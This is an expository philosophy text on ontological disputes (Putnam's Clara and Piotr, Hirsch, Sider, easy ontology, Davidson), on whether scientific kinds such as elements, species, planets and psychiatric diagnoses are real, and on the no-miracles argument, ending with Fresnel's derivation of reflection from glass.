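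The translation works only if Clara can talk about several things at once, or about sets of them, and if some individuals have no smaller parts. If every piece of matter had smaller parts without end, Piotr could find nothing for Clara's "object" to apply to. In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, Hirsch (2005) accepts Sider's point that Hirsch's own arguments do not seem to make the question of whether there are partless objects merely verbal.

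### Putnam's and Hirsch's conclusions

Putnam used the example to support what he called conceptual relativity. In his view, "object" and "exist" have many possible uses and no single absolute meaning, and nothing about the tiny world forces anyone to adopt a particular use. But once Clara has adopted hers, the number of objects is not up to her. Putnam also rejected the comparison of the world to dough that people cut with differently shaped cookie cutters. He asked what the parts of the dough are. Listing all seven gives Piotr's inventory, which is not neutral.

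Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, objects that Putnam confused languages with theories. Someone could use all of Piotr's vocabulary, including the word "part", and still deny that any two objects have a sum. To count seven objects, a person must therefore believe that sums exist, as well as use Piotr's language. "Language does not create existence," he writes. He expects the reply that Quine saw no sharp line between a language and a theory, and answers that the line is perfectly clear for the formal languages Putnam was discussing.

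This is correct if a language is only a vocabulary and a grammar. But Putnam was making a claim about meaning, and two people can use the same vocabulary with different meanings. The objection does show that Putnam's defenders need to explain when a dispute over a sentence is a real disagreement and when the two sides only use words differently.

Hirsch tests whether a dispute is verbal by imagining, for each side, a whole community that talks that way. He interprets each community charitably, so that what its members say about things in plain view comes out true or reasonable as far as possible. One of his acquaintances insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. In a community where everyone said so, "cup" would cover more things than it does in English, so that dispute is verbal. Another friend claimed that a ball thrown into the air lands much faster than it left the hand. A community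 that said this would take it back after a few experiments, so its members must have been mistaken. Similarly, someone who says that 18 rows of 7 coins make 146 coins will retract the claim after counting them.

Hirsch then applies the test to a disagreement between David Lewis and Roderick Chisholm. Suppose there is a brown pencil on the table and later a pink ball on the floor. According to Lewis, there is also an object that consists of the pencil's earlier stage and the ball's later stage, and it is first brown and then pink. Chisholm denied that any such object exists. Neither would change his mind after looking around the room more carefully.

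People who talk like Lewis can easily interpret people who talk like Chisholm by taking Chisholm's "something" to cover fewer things than theirs, just as "There's no beer" may cover only the fridge. The reverse is harder. Chisholm's followers cannot say that Lewis's "something" covers more things, because they think there are no more things to cover. But they can still translate whole sentences. For example, "There is something that is first brown and later pink" is true in Lewis's language whenever there is first something brown and later something pink. Hirsch concludes that each side speaks the truth in its own language.

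He draws this conclusion only for visible physical objects, and leaves open whether it extends to numbers and sets. It also has the odd consequence that Lewis and Chisholm would both be making mistakes about English. If the only question left is which side speaks plain English, ordinary speakers must be right, and they say that there are tables and pencils but nothing that is a pencil in the morning and a ball in the afternoon.

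Rossberg (2008), in *On the Logic of Quantifier Variance*, argues that Hirsch's view leads to inconsistency. Other critics have pressed a similar objection, known as the collapse argument, which puts both meanings into one language, as "there is-C" for Clara and "there is-P" for Piotr. Both phrases obey the usual rule that "s is F" implies "there is an F". Suppose that there is-P something partly red and partly black, and call it s. Then s is partly red and partly black, so by the rule for Clara's phrase, there is-C such a thing too. The same reasoning works for any other description and in the other direction, so the two phrases cannot differ.

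Hirsch and Warren accept this derivation within a single language, but say it doesn't apply across two. "Dogs live in the water" is true in a language just like English except that "dogs" means sharks. English speakers can admit this without concluding that dogs live in the water. Similarly, Clara can admit that "a + b exists" is true in Piotr's language without saying in her own that a + b exists. The reply works, but it means that Clara and Piotr can't pool their vocabularies unless at least one of them gives up some names or changes what "there is" means.

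### Easy ontology

The American philosopher Amie Thomasson also thinks that most philosophical disputes about existence are misguided, but her view does not require "exists" to have several meanings. In *Ontology Made Easy* (2015), she argues that things of some kind exist if the conditions for applying the word for that kind are met. Anyone who understands the word "table" knows that particles arranged in the right way, with the right history and purpose, are enough for a table. We can therefore find out whether there are tables by looking in the dining room. Similarly, if there are five books on the shelf, the number of books on the shelf is five, so there is a number. Carnap had already derived "there are numbers" from "five is a number" in much the same way.

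According to Thomasson, the bare word "object" has no such conditions, so "How many objects are there?" has no answer until someone says what kind of object they mean. The tiny world contains three individuals and four sums of two or more individuals, and Clara and Piotr have nothing further to disagree about.

Easy arguments could let people define almost anything into existence. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer gives the example of a "wishdate", a person who comes into existence whenever somebody wishes for a date. Defenders reply that a good rule must not imply anything new about matters that people could already discuss. The wishdate rule fails this test because it implies that there are more people in the room. Piotr's rule for sums passes because it implies nothing new about the three individuals.

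### Sider's argument from good theories

Sider accepts that people could use "exists" in several ways, but believes that one of them matches the world's structure better than the others. If ordinary English doesn't use the word in that way, metaphysicians could introduce a new word for the best meaning and use it to ask whether sums exist. On this view, Clara and Piotr can have a real disagreement even if their everyday languages are equally useful in practice.

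Many philosophers believe in electrons because successful physical theories need them. Sider's main argument applies the same reasoning to a theory's basic vocabulary. If good theories cannot do without a word, he thinks, it probably matches part of the world's structure. Mathematicians and physicists use "there is" in every serious theory, so "there is" probably does too.

However, the theories need only some phrase that works like "there is", and Clara's and Piotr's languages each have one. A physicist could write the laws in either language and predict the same results. To choose between the languages, Sider has to compare the simplicity of the two theories. Clara's theory doesn't need "part" as a basic term or any laws governing it, and Sider has used this kind of simplicity to argue that nothing has parts. But she needs plurals or sets to express everything that Piotr can. If physics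 requires them anyway, using them doesn't make her theory more complex, but otherwise its advantage is much less clear.

Hirsch and others reply that a choice between intertranslatable languages has no consequences. Clara and Piotr can describe the same experiments and will expect the same outcomes. Hirsch and Warren add a dilemma about Sider's new word. If sentences that use it have clear truth conditions, a charitable interpreter can again find both sides right in their own languages. If the sentences don't have clear truth conditions, it is unclear what the two sides are arguing about. Sider would answer that the world's structure can help fix a word's meaning, as Lewis thought naturalness does, so the most charitable interpretation isn't always the correct one.

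The reply about consequences also has an implication for colour words that most people would not like. People who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" can state every fact about colour that English speakers can, yet most of us think they divide things up in a worse way. If intertranslatable languages are always equally good at describing reality, "green" is no better than "grue" in this respect. Hirsch and Warren seem committed to this conclusion, because they present their view about "there is" as one application of a general principle about equivalent languages. Someone who thinks green is objectively better than grue needs another reason to reject Sider's view.

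Successful prediction gives "green" a kind of support over "grue" that it doesn't give either meaning of "there is" over the other. People who project "grue" expect blue emeralds, while nothing similar follows from Piotr's way of counting. His way of counting would make a difference only to someone who followed a rule about objects in general. Suppose that one object is behind a screen, and that Clara and Piotr each treat all objects as equally likely to be there. Clara, who counts three objects, gives a one-in-three chance that it is wholly red, and Piotr, who counts seven, gives one in seven. But the right answer depends on how the object got there. If somebody drew one of the three individuals at random, Piotr can say so in his own language, and he will also answer one in three.

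### What formal equivalence can settle

Logicians have made intertranslatability precise in several ways, one of which is definitional equivalence. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can be enlarged with definitions of the other's terms so that the two enlarged theories have exactly the same consequences. For example, suppose one theory of order uses "<" and another uses "≤". The first can define x ≤ y as "x < y or x = y", and the second can define x < y as "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". If the original axioms match, the two enlarged theories have the same theorems.

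Such definitions never add objects. Clara's theory is true only of worlds with three objects, and Piotr's only of worlds with seven, so the two are not definitionally equivalent. Morita equivalence is a looser standard that the philosophers Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson developed for comparing theories. It also lets people define new sorts of object from old ones by forming ordered lists, combining two sorts into one, keeping only the objects that meet some condition, or treating objects that are alike in some respect as a single object.

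Clara can use these tools to construct Piotr's sums. She starts with the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ordered lists of three individuals, allowing repeats. She treats two lists as the same if they contain the same individuals, so (a, a, b) and (b, a, b) both stand for a + b. This leaves seven objects, and one is part of another if every individual in its lists is also in the other's. Piotr can recover Clara's three objects by keeping only the objects with no smaller parts. Both end up with a sort that has three members and a sort that has seven, related in the same way, so their theories are Morita equivalent. The method works as long as there is a known maximum number of individuals. Without one, no fixed length of list is always enough, and Clara must go back to plurals or sets.

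Formal equivalence does not guarantee that two theories describe the same facts. The theories "All lions have stripes" and "All tigers have stripes" are definitionally equivalent, because translating "lion" as "tiger" turns the first into the second, yet the first is false and the second is true. Hirsch and Warren avoid this problem by comparing truth conditions, but concede that sentences with the same truth conditions can differ in meaning. For example, when someone like Piotr sees a brown dog beside a green turtle and says "Something here is partly brown and partly green", English may have no sentence that means exactly what he says.

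The choice of standard also depends partly on the philosophical question. Someone who thinks the number of objects is part of what a theory says will prefer definitional equivalence, while someone who agrees with Putnam will prefer the looser standard. Sider could accept that the two theories are Morita equivalent and still hold that only one lists the world's basic objects.

### Davidson's attack on conceptual schemes

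Clara and Piotr can understand each other. Some writers have suggested that people's ways of thinking could differ so much that no one could translate between them. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics that English cannot express, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. Davidson (1973) observed in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that Whorf used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn described the old science very well in modern terms.

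Davidson identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, and asked what could make an untranslatable language a scheme at all. The usual answers are that a scheme organises the world or that it fits experience. But one organises a closet by arranging the things in it, and cannot organise an empty closet. Likewise, someone who organises the world must already distinguish things in it, much as we do. Putnam makes a similar point with his question about the parts of the dough. As for fitting experience, Davidson holds that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true.

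An alien scheme would then be a language that is largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thought we cannot make sense of such a language, because we understand truth in another language only through translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German sentence.

He found partial failures of translation no more helpful to the relativist. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. The friend may have misjudged the mast or may use the word "yawl" differently. Interpreters can decide only if they assume that the friend is right about most other things, and sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether they and the friend differ in their beliefs or in their concepts.

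The weakest step in Davidson's argument is the move from what we could recognise to what could exist. He considers a case where English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but English speakers cannot translate Plutonian. He replies that we would begin to doubt whether we had correctly translated the Saturnians when they said they were translating. That may be so, but our doubt would not show that Plutonian isn't a language.

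Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only schemes that no one could translate. By Davidson's definition, Clara and Piotr share a scheme, so their inventories can both be correct. Davidson also allows that a language may have words that match nothing in another, if the speakers have enough in common to explain the gap. The argument does make Putnam's conclusion sound less dramatic, because if the number of objects is relative only to a translatable language, this is close to the familiar fact that the truth of a sentence depends on what its words mean.

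Davidson's point about the yawl is also a problem for Hirsch, who needs to separate verbal disputes from real ones. His test is whether people would retract a claim. It works well for miscounted coins, but he admits that "A whale is a big fat fish" is more complicated. A speaker who withdraws that claim after learning how whales differ from other fish was probably mistaken. John Ray knew those differences and still classified whales as fish, so his disagreement with Linnaeus was at least partly about how to use the word "fish".

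## How scientific kinds are drawn, and whether there is one right way

Scientists classifying atoms, mosquitoes, planets or illnesses face choices like the one that divided Ray and Linnaeus. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a scientific grouping a natural kind, and each account suits some sciences better than others.

### Elements and isotopes

Essentialism is the view that the members of a natural kind share an essence, a property that all of them have, that nothing else has, and that explains their other properties. The chemical elements are the standard example. Every copper atom has 29 protons, and no atom of any other element does. A neutral copper atom therefore has 29 electrons, with one in its outer shell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these outer electrons form a cloud that spreads through a piece of copper, which is why copper conducts electricity.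 Diamond and graphite look very different, but both are carbon because their atoms have six protons. The boundaries between elements are sharp because every atom has a whole number of protons.

Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons. Hydrogen has three well-known varieties, or isotopes: protium with no neutrons, deuterium with one and tritium with two. Chemists count all three as hydrogen. But deuterium also has an essence by the same definition, since every deuterium atom has one proton and one neutron, and no other atom does. Essentialism therefore allows two sets of kinds for the same atoms. Someone who believes in a single correct scheme can reply that deuterium is a sub-kind of hydrogen, so both sets fit into one hierarchy.

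In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall reports the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that chemists might have classified the elements differently. Hendry thinks early chemists mainly wanted to explain how materials turn into one another, and classifying by nuclear charge does this well. If they had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have used atomic weight too, since bonds to deuterium usually break more slowly than bonds to protium. Weight alone would have been a poor guide, because tritium and helium-3 weigh almost the same, but tritium burns like ordinary hydrogen and helium-3 reacts with almost nothing.

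Franklin-Hall adds that scientists who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might have sorted them by density. That scheme would cut across the elements, so it would not fit into the same hierarchy. Hendry does not conclude that chemists invented the elements. Magnus (2012) reports in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds* that Hendry holds that nuclear charge was a real property before anyone knew about it, and that chemists with other interests would have succeeded at a different task.

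### Species as clusters of properties

Essentialism fits living things badly, because almost any trait typical of a species is missing in some of its members. Richard Boyd proposed that many kinds are clusters of properties that some causal mechanism tends to keep together. Dogs usually have four legs and a tail, for example, because they share ancestors and develop in similar ways. No single trait is necessary, so a dog with three legs is still a dog.

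Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that convention does not determine which properties belong to a cluster. He starts from Locke's view that people sort substances by arbitrary definitions. Suppose every tested sample of a substance has dissolved in acid because of its microscopic structure. Those results are a reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if that sample is likely to have the same structure. If the substance is defined arbitrarily, there is no reason to think the next sample shares that structure. Boyd concludes that categories used for prediction have to follow the causal structure of the world, and that scientists discover what defines a kind and correct the definition as they learn more.

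Several processes can hold a species together, and they do not always produce the same groups. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of organisms that breed with each other and not with outsiders. Other biologists define it as the smallest branch of the evolutionary tree with distinguishing features, and still others define it by its ecological niche. If a lava flow divides a population of lizards and those on one side evolve a different throat colour, a biologist who defines species by branches can count two species. Some biologists who define species by breeding ask whether the lizards would mate if they met, and count one species if they would.

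Bacteria are a real example. Ereshefsky and Reydon, in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, point out that Mayr's concept does not place asexual organisms, such as bacteria, in any species. Microbiologists need stable groups that they can easily identify again, so they use genetic markers to sort bacteria into species.

Biologists who agree on a species concept can still disagree about where to apply it. The mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, the main carrier of malaria in Africa, is one of seven species that look identical, and biologists once treated all seven as one. It is now dividing into two forms that rarely interbreed. The larvae of one form grow quickly, which suits temporary puddles, while those of the other grow more slowly but are better at avoiding the predators in rice fields. Biologists could apply the word "species" to all seven, to *A. gambiae*, or to each of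 its two forms.

Magnus argues that groups at each of these levels can be natural kinds, because each helps to explain something. In Magnus's view, though, the general category "species" is not a natural kind, because biologists have no strong reason to apply the label at one level rather than another. The level they choose affects how many species they count. Between 1982 and 2007, the number of recognised lemur species in Madagascar rose from 36 to 83. The primatologist Ian Tattersall attributed the increase mostly to biologists promoting subspecies to species and splitting nocturnal lemurs that look alike into separate species.

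Ereshefsky and Reydon object to Boyd's account on the grounds that many biologists do not group organisms by shared traits. A population that has just branched off has almost the same traits as its parent population, yet biologists who classify by ancestry separate the two. Chakravartty, in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, answers that knowing an organism's ancestry also supports inferences, for instance about how species are related and how natural selection has acted on them. This reply defends the link between kinds and inference, but it doesn't fully defend Boyd, because members of a group defined by ancestry need to share only an ancestor, not a cluster of traits.

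### Linnaean ranks

Biologists also give groups of species a rank, such as genus, family or class, in a system that goes back to Linnaeus. Most regard these ranks as conventions. No theory determines how many species a genus should contain. One rule of thumb is 30 to 40, because people can remember about that many.

The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks this attitude is too sceptical, since biologists keep using the ranks. His example is a red fox called Rufus, who has partly retractable claws, as do Arctic foxes and Cape foxes. He says they share this trait because they all belong to the genus *Vulpes*. Membership in the dog family, Canidae, explains fewer of Rufus's traits but explains them in more animals. Devitt concludes that ranks have some theoretical use, because a group's rank roughly indicates how widely its explanations apply.

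Haber, Berensen and Cooper, in *A Conventional View*, reply with the history of the same foxes. As recently as 1992, biologists put the Arctic fox in its own genus, *Alopex*, so the ranks did not support Devitt's inference. Studies of the evolutionary tree then indicated that the Arctic fox belongs on the same branch as the other true foxes, and in 2004 two biologists proposed moving it to *Vulpes*. The genus became a good guide to shared traits because taxonomists had made it match the tree. Haber and colleagues therefore call the ranks "informational proxies", a convenient way to reach knowledge that comes from elsewhere. The philosopher David Hull had pointed out that biologists can derive a ranked classification from an evolutionary tree, but can infer almost nothing about the tree from the ranks alone.

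Devitt disputes this reading, saying that he attributes the explanations to the groups, not to their ranks. That brings the two sides closer. Biologists can be wrong about which foxes share an ancestor in a way that they can't be wrong about whether the group is a genus or a subfamily. Ranks help people remember names and look things up, even if no theory of ranks is true. When ranks also help people predict traits, they depend on a theory of descent that biologists believe. Some biologists now use the PhyloCode, a set of naming rules that has no ranks and covers only species and complete branches of the evolutionary tree.

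### Promiscuous realism and psychiatric diagnoses

The philosopher John Dupré used the name "promiscuous realism" for his view that many classification schemes pick out real kinds, even though the schemes cut across each other, and that scientists are not the only people who find such kinds. If fishers make good predictions with a category of fish that includes whales, then by Dupré's reasoning it is as genuine as "mammal". Similarly, Chakravartty mentions that many indigenous peoples classify bats with birds. Both usually fly, have light bones, eat fruit or insects and spread seeds. Someone who wants to know which animals will help a cleared forest grow back would do better with this category than with "mammal".

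Psychiatric diagnoses are a harder case. Under the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two patients may share only one symptom. The diagnosis resembles one of Boyd's clusters because no particular symptom is necessary. But nobody has found a property that defines depression the way atomic number defines an element, and it is unclear whether one mechanism or several produce the symptoms.

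A promiscuous realist can group patients both by symptoms and by causes. Grouping by symptoms might predict how an illness will develop, while grouping by causes might help researchers find a treatment, and each could follow a real pattern. Dupré's view allows different classifications for different purposes, but a diagnosis based on a false belief about symptoms still fails to identify a real disease. For example, doctors once believed that childlessness gave women delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath, and some concluded that there was a disease called hysteria. Franklin-Hall notes that childlessness does not have this cluster of effects.

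### The 2006 definition of a planet

In 2006, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet of our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to make itself nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This left eight planets. Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its region with many other bodies in the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune. One of them, Eris, is 27% more massive than Pluto. Demoting Pluto had a precedent. Some astronomers called Ceres a planet after its discovery in 1801, until others found many more asteroids near it.

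Many planetary scientists object that a definition based on roundness, without the condition about orbits, serves their research better. They study what happens on and inside a body, which depends more on its size and composition than on what else is near its orbit. The astronomer Mike Brown, who helped discover Eris and accepts its exclusion, also says that roundness roughly marks the point where interesting geological processes begin. Under the broadest version of this definition, any round body too small to be a star is a planet, including Pluto, Ceres and our Moon.

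The astronomer David Weintraub criticized the condition about orbits. Thousands of asteroids called Trojans share Jupiter's orbit, so Jupiter might seem to fail the condition too. Weintraub also complained that the condition is not about the physics of the body itself.

Magnus replies that the Trojans show how strongly Jupiter dominates its orbit. They gather around two points, 60 degrees ahead of Jupiter and 60 degrees behind it, where a small body can keep a stable position relative to Jupiter and the Sun. Astronomers calculate these points by considering only the Sun and Jupiter. By contrast, they can say where the Kuiper Belt is without mentioning Pluto. Magnus therefore defines a planet more briefly as an object, other than a star, that is massive enough to dominate its orbit around a star. A planet's mass explains why smaller bodies nearby hit it, fly away, become its moons, collect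 at the stable points or settle into orbits timed to its own. Pluto, for example, goes around the Sun twice for every three orbits of Neptune.

This is a good answer to Weintraub but not to a geologist, who may have no use for a category based on orbits. Magnus accepts that round bodies form a natural kind too. The solar system could have eight planets or more than a dozen, depending on which kind astronomers call planets, and counting round moons would raise the number further. But Magnus argues that it cannot have nine, because no known physical difference separates the traditional nine from everything else, and any reason to include Pluto is also a reason to include Eris.

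### Accounts that include the aims of inquiry

Magnus makes this dependence on the question part of the definition of a natural kind. A category is a natural kind for a field of inquiry if scientists can predict and explain things in that field using a scheme that includes it, and could not do so using any scheme that left it out. The second condition excludes categories that contribute nothing. Chemists could add "unicorn" to their categories and still succeed, but they would succeed equally well without it. The condition also excludes categories in fields where almost any scheme would work. For example, there are endless ways to classify the possible activities for a pleasant afternoon in San Diego, and nearly all of them would lead to one. Since few scientific categories are strictly indispensable, Magnus also allows a kind to be more or less natural, depending on how much worse scientists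 could predict and explain things without it.

Ereshefsky and Reydon think that Magnus and others focus too narrowly on prediction and explanation, when some scientists mainly want categories that are stable and easy to identify. Their grounded functionality account requires a classification to achieve whatever aim its users have for it, and to do so because of how the world is. Mayr's species concept meets this requirement if interbreeding produces groups that evolve as units, and the microbiologists' concept does if their markers pick out stable groups.

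The pheneticists, a school of biologists popular in the 1960s, wanted to classify organisms by overall similarity without relying on any theory. But they needed theory to decide which similarities to count, which is the difficulty that Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem raises.

The requirement about the world excludes categories that people create entirely by definition. "Canadian permanent resident" may be useful to a political scientist, but a government decides who qualifies, and no experiment could show that its definition was wrong. Ereshefsky and Reydon do allow some categories that depend on people. Chemists make new compounds, and a diagnosis can affect the behaviour of the people who receive it, but researchers' hypotheses about either can still turn out to be wrong.

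Franklin-Hall starts from a problem for realists. Scientists' interests influence their categories, as Hendry's example suggests. If the natural kinds don't depend on anyone's interests, it would be a remarkable coincidence if scientists had developed the interests that lead to them. Scientists with very different interests could do just as well by their own standards, so they would have no sign that they were mistaken. The problem is most serious for unique realists, because if there are many real kinds, as pluralists believe, people with different interests could each find some of them without unusual luck.

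Franklin-Hall's solution is to let natural kinds depend on inquirers, but to require that a category serve most of our "neighboring agents" as well as us. These are possible inquirers whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. Without this requirement, if our only aim were to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four things would be a natural kind, which is absurd. Categories that meet the requirement are bottlenecks, because inquirers with different purposes all end up using them. "Neuron" is one such category. Neurons vary in many ways, but they all tend to release signalling chemicals in response to such chemicals, and this helps to explain many different abilities in animals from snails to seals.

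Ereshefsky and Reydon object that nobody can check which categories merely possible inquirers would use. Comparing existing sciences and cultures provides some evidence, but only about people who exist. Franklin-Hall's account also leaves unclear how different from us an inquirer can be and still count, and she accepts that people set this limit.

### Whether these accounts are still realist

Franklin-Hall calls the bottleneck account anti-realist, while Magnus and Boyd call themselves realists. Chakravartty argues that views like theirs are either ambiguous or a form of conventionalism, on which a group is a kind partly because people treat it as one. Traditional realists hold that kinds exist whether or not anyone thinks they do. They can allow people's interests to select among existing kinds, but not to help make something a kind. Chakravartty finds passages in Magnus that fit each of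 these roles for interests, and notes that Boyd later called natural kinds "social constructions".

A realist who uses predictive success as the filter for kinds has to accept a huge number of them, since many different groupings support good predictions. Chakravartty thinks this leads to a dilemma. The realist might count only the groupings that scientists use, or only the important ones, but those limits reflect human preferences, so the resulting kinds are conventional. Without any limit, the realist must say that every grouping that supports predictions exists independently of what people think, including money, which is money only because people believe it is.

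The best reply to the example of money, as with marriage, is that only the grouping, not its members, has to be independent of us. Even Franklin-Hall, who rejects realism, grants realists this point. Banknotes would be just paper if nobody accepted them, but whether printing more of them raises prices does not depend on whether anyone regards money as a natural kind.

The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer, because no one has a precise test for which useful groupings are real. Magnus replies that people's interests determine which questions they ask, and the world then determines which categories they can use to answer them. For example, biologists could agree to make genera twice as large, but their agreement could not change the Arctic fox's ancestry. Someone who calls both "genus" and *Vulpes* conventional would still need a way to distinguish what biologists can choose from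 what they can't.

Chakravartty accepts most of this. He allows that properties, similarities and causes can make statements about kinds objectively true, and denies only that kinds exist in addition to these. The argument therefore succeeds against philosophers who believe that kinds are extra entities, but pluralist realists can accept it and give up very little, because their view requires only real divisions.

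### Real divisions without a single scheme

In each of these cases, people make some choices and the world settles the rest.

| Case | Rival schemes | What people choose | What they cannot choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | By nuclear charge, by charge and weight, or by density | Which behaviour of matter to explain | Which atoms have 29 protons |
| Species | By interbreeding, ancestry or niche | Which process to follow, and at what level | Which mosquitoes interbreed |
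| Depression | By symptoms or by causes | Whether to predict the illness or look for its origin | Whether the patients share a cause |
| Planets | By orbit or by roundness | Whether to study orbits or geology | Whether Pluto differs in kind from Eris |
| Linnaean ranks | With ranks or without | How large a genus should be | Which foxes share an ancestor |

Rival classification schemes are good evidence that there is no single right scheme, but weak evidence that the categories aren't real. Astronomers have at least two good definitions of a planet, and the traditional list of nine planets fits neither. If people had simply imposed the categories, a list of nine planets would have been as good as a list of eight.

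A unique realist can still respond in two ways. The first is to say that only the kinds of fundamental physics are natural. The philosopher Paul Churchland tentatively took this view, partly because there would be no chemical elements if all matter were squeezed as tightly as in a neutron star. This keeps the scheme unique, but it makes copper and *Anopheles gambiae* merely practical categories. The view also no longer explains why some practical categories work so much better than others.

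The other response is to put every real division into one inventory, including species defined by ancestry, species defined by interbreeding, planets defined by orbit and planets defined by roundness. There would then be only one complete list, but pluralists could accept it too, because a biologist counting the lemur species in Madagascar would still have to choose which definition of species to use.

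## Whether success shows that categories match the world

Chemists keep the category "copper" and biologists keep *Vulpes* because predictions based on them work. Khalidi, Magnus and Boyd take this kind of success as a sign that a category matches a real division in the world. Their inference is an instance of a more general argument that Putnam made in the 1970s, before he turned against metaphysical realism. He argued that if scientific realism were wrong, science could succeed only by a miracle (Stemeroff 2022).

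### The no-miracles argument

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Approximately true theories usually succeed.
2. Theories whose central terms refer to real things usually succeed.
3. The theories of the advanced sciences do succeed.
4. Therefore, these theories are probably approximately true, and their central terms probably refer to real things.

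Here, a theory counts as successful if people can use it to make correct predictions, explain many kinds of things and intervene in nature. Such success does not logically guarantee that the theory is true, just as a wet street does not guarantee that it has rained, because a pipe may have burst. The argument from success to truth therefore also depends on the claim that nothing else explains the success of science as well as truth does.

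Boyd applies a version of this argument to categories. He starts from Goodman's question about which generalisations people may extend to new cases. A chemist who finds that one sample of pure copper melts at 1,085 °C will expect the same of all copper, but nobody would generalise from one candle's melting point to all wax. The chemist relies on a background theory that all copper has the same atomic structure, while waxes are mixtures of different substances.

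Boyd argues that scientists routinely depend on background theories. They test a hypothesis only against rivals that these theories make plausible, and guard only against the experimental errors that the theories suggest. Their judgements rest partly on the theories' claims about unobservable things, and they revise those judgements when the theories change. Since the method is reliable, Boyd concludes that the background theories are approximately true about unobservable things too. "Gene" is useful for predictions because scientists have fitted the category to real causes, whereas the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary because nobody needs it for predictions.

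Boyd admits that an empiricist, who doubts that anyone can know about unobservable causes, could accept every step except the last. For the empiricist, background theories are a record of which generalisations have held up so far, and scientists extend that record by ordinary induction. Both sides can agree that useful categories follow the causal structure of the world, but the empiricist means only that some observable properties regularly occur together. The American philosopher Arthur Fine objected that the argument is circular. Scientists often accept a theory because it best explains the evidence. Realists defend realism in the same way, as the best explanation of the success of science, so their argument will not persuade anyone who distrusts that method.

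### Successful theories about things that do not exist

Laudan's main objection is historical. He lists twelve theories that were once successful, but some of their central terms refer to nothing by present standards. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, the vital forces of physiology, and caloric, a fluid that chemists used to explain how heat spreads. Another is the ether, a medium that physicists believed filled space and carried light as air carries sound.

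The ether theory led to a surprising prediction. In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition with a theory of light as waves. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which he thought absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

Laudan also gives examples of theories that failed although they concerned real things. In the eighteenth century, the atomic theory did so badly that most chemists abandoned it, and geologists had little success with continental drift for about thirty years. Scientists can name the right things and still be wrong about most of what those things do. It is also unclear whether approximately true theories must succeed. If "approximately true" means that more of a theory's consequences are true than false, the consequences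 tested so far could still all be false.

Some realists reply that their argument applies only to mature sciences. Laudan answers that they tend to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, which rules out counterexamples by definition. Realists might also say that only some of a successful theory's central terms need to refer to real things. But then a successful test supports only part of the theory, and Laudan points out that realists wanted a reason to believe its deepest claims.

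Many philosophers have drawn a stronger conclusion from such cases, that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false, as so many earlier ones did. This argument is called the pessimistic induction. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, discusses the charge that both this argument and the no-miracles argument neglect base rates. Suppose that every true theory succeeds, that 5% of false theories also succeed, and that 100 out of 10,000 theories are true. Then 100 true theories and 495 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has only a 17% chance of being true. If scientists become better at inventing theories, and 5,000 of their next 10,000 are true, a successful theory among these has a 95% chance of being true.

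The first 10,000 theories would supply plenty of examples for a list like Laudan's, but they would be a poor guide to the second 10,000. Nobody knows the real proportions. Worrall replies that the critics have refuted only misguided formulations of the two arguments. Even so, the calculation shows that neither success alone nor a list of past failures shows whether a theory is probably true. Examining how a false theory succeeded is more useful.

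### Fresnel's equations for reflected light

When light falls on a window, the glass reflects some of it and lets the rest in. In the early 1820s, Fresnel worked out how much it reflects. He assumed that light is a sideways vibration of the ether. In the simplest case, the vibration is parallel to the surface of the glass. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass. Let f, g and h be the sizes of the vibration in the incoming, reflected and refracted light.

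The ether must not tear at the surface, so the vibrations on the two sides have to match:

f + g = h

Energy must also balance. The energy that a beam carries each second is proportional to the density of the ether (ρ), the speed of light in it (c), the square of the vibration and the width of the beam. The width is proportional to cos i outside the glass and to cos r inside, so

ρ₁c₁ cos i (f² − g²) = ρ₂c₂ cos r h²

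Fresnel supposed that the ether is equally stiff everywhere but denser in glass, which would explain why light travels more slowly there. Together with the law of refraction, c₁/c₂ = sin i / sin r, this implies that ρ₂c₂/ρ₁c₁ also equals sin i / sin r. Substituting this, and dividing both sides by f + g, gives

(f − g) cos i sin r = (f + g) sin i cos r

and therefore

g/f = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

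For example, if light strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and g/f is about −0.30. The minus sign means that reflection reverses the vibration. The square of this number is the fraction of the light's energy that the glass reflects, about 9%, which is correct.

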